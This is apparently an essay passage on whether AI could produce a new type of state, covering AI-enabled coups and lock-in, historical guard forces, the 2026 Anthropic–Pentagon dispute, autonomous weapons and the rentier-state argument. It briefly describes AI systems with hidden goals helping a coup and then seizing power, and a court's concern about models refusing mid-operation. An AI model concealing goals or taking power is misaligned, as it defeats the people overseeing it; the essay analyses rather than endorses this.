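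Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that dictators today can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders, and that AI would lift that limit. The Decoder lists the four technologies he feared most in the hands of autocrats: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that gives strategic advice. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes his description of "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones".

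Amodei doesn't oppose all AI weapons for democracies, but he worries, according to The Decoder, that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Critics accuse his company of stoking fear to limit competition, and it does have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. But his central claim doesn't depend on his motives. La Boétie, who had no such interest, also argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of many people.

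If a head of state did take power with machines that obeyed only him and that he could maintain without help, one man would rule, as in any tyranny, and no law would bind him, as in Chapman's police states. But his rule would depend on nobody's cooperation. That answer to the third question would be unlike any earlier one, so by the standard of the three questions the state would be a new type.

### Whether such rule could last forever

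Forethought adds that a coup leader could stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems to preserve and pursue his goals. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, had already set out the reasoning. Successors change the regimes they inherit. Stalin's dismantled much of his terror, and Mao's abandoned his economic policies within a few years. But computers can copy a set of goals exactly, and AI systems that do not age could keep enforcing them. The paper concludes that an institution relying on such systems could keep the same goals for millions of years, unless something outside it intervened.

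Svolik's figures give a rough idea of how much safer a dictator would have to become. If AI had prevented every removal by insiders without affecting the other dangers, 98 of the 303 removals would remain. Assuming constant rates of removal, a dictator would then have lasted about three times as long before someone forced him out. If AI had also stopped uprisings and public pressure, only assassins and foreign powers would have threatened him, and he would have lasted about eight times as long, which for an average one-man regime is still less than a century.

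A regime could be permanent only if its yearly risk of falling, from all causes including foreign war and faulty software, were almost zero. One with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred years. The most confident predictions of permanent rule usually involve a single world government, because it would have no foreign enemies.

Even so, a long reign does not make a new type of state. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries, and nobody classes it separately from monarchies that lasted sixty years. None of the three questions is about how long a state lasts. If a machine-backed dictatorship proved permanent because nobody could remove the ruler, it would have been a new type of state from its first day, and its permanence would be a consequence.

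Permanence might itself make a difference after the ruler died. If his machines kept enforcing his orders and no living person could revise them, a dead man would still rule the state, which would be a new answer to the question "who rules?" as well. Constitutions and endowments also bind people to the wishes of the dead, but living judges can reinterpret them and politicians can amend them. English law generally limits private trusts to 125 years so that the dead do not control property forever.

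### Guards who took power

For two thousand years, rulers have tried to rely less on their own subjects for armed force. They usually did this by arming outsiders who depended entirely on the ruler and had no family or land in the country.

Relying on paid soldiers often ended badly for the ruler. Augustus, whose soldiers depended on him for pay, created the Praetorian Guard. In AD 41 some of its officers murdered the emperor Caligula, and the guardsmen made his uncle Claudius emperor. Claudius promised each of them 15,000 sesterces. In 193 the Guard killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it, and auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus, who offered 25,000 sesterces a man.

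The Abbasid caliph al-Mutasim, who ruled from 833 to 842, bought Turkish slaves from Central Asia and trained them as soldiers. He moved with them to a new capital at Samarra, away from the people of Baghdad. In 861 Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs reigned over the next nine years, and at least three of them died violently. In Egypt, slave soldiers called mamluks killed their sultan in 1250, took the throne and kept it until 1517.

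The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and raised many of them as infantry known as janissaries. In 1622 janissaries deposed the young sultan Osman II, who had reportedly planned to replace them, and he was dead within days. The sultans could not get rid of the janissaries until 1826, when Mahmud II had artillery troops loyal to him shell their barracks.

Some guards stayed loyal to their employers. Hundreds of Swiss Guards died defending the palace of Louis XVI in August 1792. Foreigners who hope to go home with their pay have less reason to seize power than soldiers who have settled near the ruler. Iran's government used foreign militias against protesters in January 2026, and they did not turn on it.

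The guards who took power generally had interests of their own, could act together, and faced no comparable force nearby. AI would change the first of these conditions most. Drones don't share a guard's interest in higher pay or a governorship for his son, so if their designers succeeded in making them do only what the ruler wanted, he would have solved a problem that caliphs and sultans could not.

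But machines would be better than guards at acting together. Janissaries who wanted to depose a sultan had to persuade each other, and some could stay loyal or warn him. Thousands of drones that run copies of the same model have the same flaws, so an error or a stolen password could turn them all against the ruler at once. Forethought accepts that AI systems with hidden goals might help someone carry out a coup and later seize power themselves. The ruler would then have repeated al-Mutasim's mistake of relying on a force that could take power for itself.

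### Engineers, chips and satellites

Even obedient machines need people to build, repair and supply them, so a ruler might only replace one group of essential supporters with another. The new group's power depends on what it provides.

In July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link to an operator killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that investigators found a consumer Nvidia minicomputer, which sells from $249, inside two of the drones used in the attack. Nvidia says it does not sell these modules in Russia, but buyers can find them on resale markets, so its refusal to supply them gave it no control over the weapon.

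The American company SpaceX had much more influence because it can switch off the service it provides. In February 2026 it cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation. Russia then relied more heavily on networks in which drones relay signals to one another. A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers has the same kind of control, but once a government has the model on its own machines, the company can withhold only the next version.

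The most capable AI systems would need large data centres, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips. A chip boycott would hurt a ruler badly within a few years, but soldiers who refuse orders can bring him down within hours. During a boycott, he could find another supplier or threaten the one he had.

Engineers are closer to soldiers in this respect, because they can stop work the same day. A dictator who relied on 200 of them would have a winning coalition of 200 at most, and the worked example suggests they would be expensive. He would have changed the type of state, because engineers would hold the position officers held before. But they could still unseat him, as the mamluks unseated their sultan. He would stop depending on people only if AI could also maintain and improve itself, which is why Forethought considers the automation of AI research so important.

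### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a supplier can refuse a government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The contract barred the department from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was then the only leading AI model on the military's classified networks. When the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

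The government tried to make this refusal expensive. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and sued.

The courts split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked Trump's ban. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope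 Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms.

The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the risk turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

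The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

So far, Anthropic has kept its limits on how the military may use Claude, but it could not stop the military from using another supplier's model for the purposes it refused. Its leverage was greatest while no replacement was ready. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

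The appeals court's reasoning also conflicts with the main safeguard against AI-enabled coups. Forethought recommends that military AI refuse illegal orders, even from a leader who insists that they are legal. The majority treated a model's capacity to refuse as grounds for keeping it out of the armed forces. They were reasonably concerned that soldiers could die if a system stopped working during a battle. But if an army accepts only systems that never refuse, those systems will also obey illegal orders, which Forethought fears could enable a coup.

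A dictator could seize a reluctant supplier's computers or arrest its staff, and no judge like Lin would stop him. Suppliers may also prefer seeking influence in government to refusing to supply it. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, are among the leaders of a Pentagon panel on future military technology. Watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy.

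### What armies and police had deployed by late 2026

No ruler has yet replaced their soldiers with machines. In the most common form of weapon autonomy, a person still chooses the target, and software only steers the drone for the last part of its flight, when jamming may have cut the radio link. Russia and Ukraine both now use this method routinely. Dozens of military units already use one Ukrainian drone whose onboard computer takes over for the final 500 metres, according to KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

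Operators launched the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia towards a petrol station without designating a target. One drone's software chose a target, probably propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck an apartment building. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites another analyst's assessment that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

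These weapons still need soldiers to launch them, but the number of soldiers needed may fall quickly. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. If that ratio held in real operations, 500 people could control 100,000 drones. However, the claim comes only from state media, and controlling a swarm is much easier in a demonstration than in battle.

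The United States is moving more slowly than its announcements might suggest. By late September, its air force had received the first two of its new uncrewed jets for experiments at a base in Nevada. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade to fly alongside piloted jets. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that set deadlines for settling its details.

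No treaty specifically restricts these weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules at a conference in Geneva in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments instead gave experts two years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding. The convention they were meeting under applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances, so even a strict new protocol might leave a government free to use autonomous weapons against its own protesters.

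Police robots are still far from that. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that nearly 50 traffic robots worked in about eight Chinese cities in August. They direct cars and warn cyclists without helmets, but carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone. Police in Hangzhou say the robots cut the pressure on officers at major junctions by 30 to 50 per cent at peak hours, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). In September, officials in the Bantian area opened a police station with humanoid robots, robot dogs and drones. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* says the authorities intend the robots to assist officers, not replace them.

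The closest thing to a robot for putting down unrest is a humanoid called Fuxi, which the Chinese state arms company NORINCO displayed in August with a shield and baton. Finance.ua's *Гуманоїдні роботи для протидії масовим заворушенням* reports that it can push people back with the shield and that an operator can control it remotely. It is still in testing, and nothing shown in public suggests that it uses force without a human decision.

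In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security forbids its officers to arrest or search anyone based solely on an AI system's output. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive its prohibitions if the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* quotes a civil-liberties lawyer who points out that the chief AI officer doesn't have to notify Congress or the public.

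To hold a capital, a ruler needs forces that can guard ministries, search houses, tell loyal units from rebel ones and take prisoners. Drones can already kill people in the street, and that threat might keep the population indoors for a while. But the autonomous weapons in use by December 2026 mostly recognise a few kinds of object and fly into them, and people still load, launch and repair the weapons.

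## Work and taxes: rulers who need fewer productive citizens

Most governments raise money by taxing what people earn and spend, so a ruler with an automated army would still need a working population to pay for it, unless machines did most of the work too. Some historians think many Europeans won political rights because rulers needed them as taxpayers and recruits. If AI did the work, rulers would lose one of their main reasons for granting such rights.

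### How taxpayers and recruits won rights

Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live off their own property and to levy taxes only for war. War then became much more expensive, and taxes rarely fell back to their old level. During the Napoleonic Wars, taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of Britain's national income. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European rulers built tax offices, police forces and courts largely as by-products of paying for war. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal.

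Ten years later, Tilly's *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* traced the same process in France. Armies grew so large after about 1750 that rulers relied less on mercenaries and more on their own subjects, whom they also taxed to pay the troops. In 1792 the French revolutionaries gave the vote to wage-earners without property, largely on the grounds that men who might have to fight for a government should help choose it. The next spring the Republic demanded more troops, and much of western France rebelled. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd called for killing the "patriots" who were sending them to die. The bargain therefore developed through a long series of fights and was never formally negotiated.

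Tilly concluded that governments are more likely to consult their citizens, and to be bound by the answer, if they tax heavily at home instead of relying on exports for revenue. He thought defeat in war or the end of colonial rule could also lead to democracy. Citizenship alone didn't guarantee it, since Mussolini, Hitler and Franco all emphasized citizenship.

### Two arguments that AI ends the bargain

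Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve people for two reasons. People can steer the state deliberately, for example by voting, and the state can't function without their work. AI would remove the second reason roughly as follows:

1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and firms that keep employing people lose business to firms that don't.
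2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the government collects less from workers and more from the profits of AI.
3. Schools and other spending that makes people productive no longer bring in much revenue.
4. Ignoring citizens becomes cheaper, and the government makes fewer concessions to them.

Competition between firms and between countries is enough to drive these changes without anyone planning them. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control as well. They might still pass laws while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and interpreted existing law. That would make it unclear who rules, as well as whose cooperation rule depends on.

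Drago and Laine (2025) say in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. In their account, companies automate the most junior jobs first and work upwards, until even exceptionally talented people aren't worth hiring. Social mobility stops, and owning capital or controlling AI matters far more than ability. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools.

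Both arguments draw on the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its own people's work. The "intelligence curse" is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with great mineral wealth to have worse governments and poorer citizens than expected. Rentier states have existed for decades, so they are the closest thing to a test of these arguments.

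### How different the revenue looks

Saudi Arabia's finance ministry reported revenue of about 1,259 billion riyals for 2024, of which about 757 billion, or 60 per cent, came from oil. (*The Intelligence Curse* gives 75 per cent, which fits earlier years better.) Saudis pay no income tax on their wages. In the same fiscal year, the US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion, 84 per cent of it from income and payroll taxes on individuals and 11 per cent from taxes on company profits.

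If the United States came to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, and total revenue stayed the same, company taxes would have to rise from 11 to 60 per cent of revenue, and taxes on individuals would fall from 84 to 35 per cent. The government would collect almost three-fifths less from individuals than it does now, but would still depend on them for about a third of its revenue. Some of the 84 per cent comes from taxes on dividends and capital gains, which automation would probably increase.

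Taxing people doesn't automatically give them a say, either. Saudi Arabia tripled its sales tax to 15 per cent in 2020 without offering an elected parliament in return.

### What oil did to democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) ran one of the first careful statistical tests of this question. He scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997, and compared each score with the country's oil exports relative to its economy five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the country's own earlier score. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports was associated with a drop of 0.49 points in the democracy score. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, the drop was 1.5 points.

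Ross also tested whether taxation explained the link between oil and weaker democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. This suggests that low taxation accounts for part of the effect but probably not most of it. Ross's other possible explanations included patronage and spending on internal security, both of which a government could also fund with AI revenue. But his measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so a state funded by taxing AI companies would count in his data as a taxing state, not a rentier one.

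The usual definition of a rentier state raises the same difficulty, because it requires that foreigners pay the rents. A government whose AI companies sold to the whole world would come close to meeting that definition, but one that taxed companies serving the home market would not.

Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used comparisons of this kind to challenge his result. They suspected that oil states differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil, and they collected data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found signs of a resource curse in eight. Resources and democracy rose together in 19 countries, and there was no clear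 pattern in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, went through the same data and replied that two centuries of history had hidden a recent change. Foreign companies used to keep much of the profit from oil. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and one study they cite puts the governments' share of the profits at 50 per cent in the early 1960s and 98 per cent by 1974. The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy diverged soon afterwards:

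| Period | Countries without oil | Countries with oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil has about a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, and one with oil about 27 per cent. Andersen and Ross also found the change when they compared each country with itself over time. But oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent later used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect.

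*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews the field, including Ross's own side of the argument. It reports a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy, and notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become a democracy since 1960. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships last is stronger than the evidence that it undermines existing democracies, on which studies disagree.

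If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should mostly prolong dictatorships that already exist. The timing of the oil effect also suggests that who gets the money matters. As long as AI companies keep most of their profits, a ruler is in roughly the same position as the ruler of an oil state in the 1950s.

### Old monarchies with new money

Rentier states look like extensions of older types. The Saud family founded its kingdom in 1932, six years before prospectors found oil there in commercial quantities, and still rules by right of birth. Angola's ruling party has governed since independence in 1975. Political scientists classify these countries with monarchies and party regimes that have no oil.

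The money also did not determine how rulers treated people. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received a little over $8,000 a year per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the south of the country.

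Drago and Laine doubt this would help people under a dictator with advanced AI, because he could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. If they are right, Equatorial Guinea is the better comparison, though it too is a familiar kind of dictatorship.

The case for a new type of state starts from the possibility that an automated economy would need none of the people on whom rentier states still depend. Gulf monarchies rely on foreign workers, who make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population, and on foreigners to buy their oil. Some also need foreign protectors, as Kuwait did in 1991, when an American-led coalition restored its emir to power.

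However, people whose work is needed don't always have power, as Weber said of slaves. Tilly notes that employers like foreign workers partly because the threat of expulsion makes the workers compliant. Buyers have more influence over revenue, but not obviously over who rules. Saudi oil income fell by more than four-fifths between 1981 and 1986, and the royal family stayed in power.

Iran is a better example for those who expect AI to create a new type of state. Oil largely funded the Shah's government, but in the autumn of 1978 his oil workers went on strike. Production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to about one and a half million, and in January he left the country. He had barely needed taxpayers, but he had still needed tens of thousands of people to extract the oil, and their refusal to work helped end his rule.

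Every earlier state has depended on people to grow its food, dig its ore or pump its oil. If machines did all this work and maintained themselves, workers could no longer help bring down rulers, as they have in the past. The answer to the third question would then be different from the answer for any earlier state. But this requires close to full automation. A ruler who still needed 20,000 technicians would depend on them much as the Shah depended on oil workers, unless the technicians were easier to replace.

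Oil also runs out, which gives rulers some reason to educate people for whatever comes next. Drago and Laine point out that AI gives them no such reason.

### What AI can do and what it has replaced

AI's ability to do paid work has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

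That score measures how well an agent can do the kinds of projects people already do on a computer. It doesn't measure how many freelancers have lost work, and it doesn't cover the work of nurses, plumbers or farmhands. A client who hired the best agent for every project would get unsatisfactory work more than half the time, and would have to pay someone to check the results.

Evidence of actual replacement is thinner and older. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found that by 2024 chatbots had made almost no difference to their pay or hours. In August 2025, however, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported from American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative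 to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Both findings could be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting anybody's pay. The decline among young workers also fits Drago and Laine's prediction that automation starts at the bottom. But the data predate the agents of 2026, so they can't show what those agents have done to jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues write that American workers have received a stable share of national income, around 60 per cent, for over a century. On a narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline happened before chatbots came into use, and economists have blamed it on trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. AI may be adding to the decline, but the figure alone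 can't show whether it is.

The first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument has clearly begun, at least for work done at a computer. The second step has made little progress. In fiscal year 2024, the American government still collected nearly eight times as much tax from individuals as from company profits.

### Countries where institutions came first

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Ross found no visible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Several countries that lead in AI are also established democracies, so Norway may be a better comparison for them than Saudi Arabia.

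Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway. Their own figures support a stronger reply, since oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and much of the rest comes from people who work. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the government had no financial use for its citizens.

### Voters who pay little tax

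Pensioners do little paid work and mostly receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is a problem for the view that governments look after people for an economic return. Drago and Laine, though, list votes as a separate reason for governments to look after people, and they consider democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the people AI might impoverish still have considerable political power, and that the US government could tax or expropriate the leading AI companies, or ban some kinds of automation. Voters could therefore act while employers still need them.

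Kulveit and colleagues worry that if the government taxes AI and hands the money out, citizens will come to depend on it for their income, which would give it a new hold over them. Alaska, which has had no personal income tax since 1980 and pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, offers some evidence. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half. He became very unpopular, and in 2018 voters chose a candidate who promised to restore it. Residents who lived partly on the state's money could still punish the governor who controlled it, because they could vote and he had to leave when his term ended. Alaska also belongs to a larger democracy, whose courts would have stopped him from cancelling the election. Without those checks, a dictator who paid the same dividend could withhold it from anyone he liked.

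### Governments that bargain with companies

If revenue came from a few AI companies, a government would have to bargain with their owners instead of with millions of workers. Ireland is already partly in this position. In 2023 company taxes supplied about 27 per cent of its tax revenue, and ten corporate groups paid around half of them. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government fought the order in court alongside Apple and lost in 2024. Ireland has remained a democracy, but the case suggests how far a government will go to please a large taxpayer.

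There is some precedent for owners running the state. Tilly observed that in Venice and Holland, where protecting trade mattered more to the state than war or conquest, the merchants it protected tended to run it. An AI oligarchy of that kind would be an old type of state based on a new industry.

But owners often lose to a ruler who has an army. Oil companies with far more political experience than any AI company lost their wells to governments in the 1970s. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, and a state company ended up with most of its assets. Data centres, like oil wells, are hard to move, but engineers can leave and models can be copied abroad quickly. A ruler who seized an AI company might be left with its buildings and outdated software.

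Governments and AI companies have already begun to haggle over revenue. In August 2025 the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Congress had not voted for such a tax. Tilly describes how Louis XIII and Louis XIV raised money for their wars in a similar way, by selling charters and privileges. Louis XIV and Louis XV never had to summon France's national assembly, the Estates General, and Louis XVI had to do so only when the money ran out in 1789.
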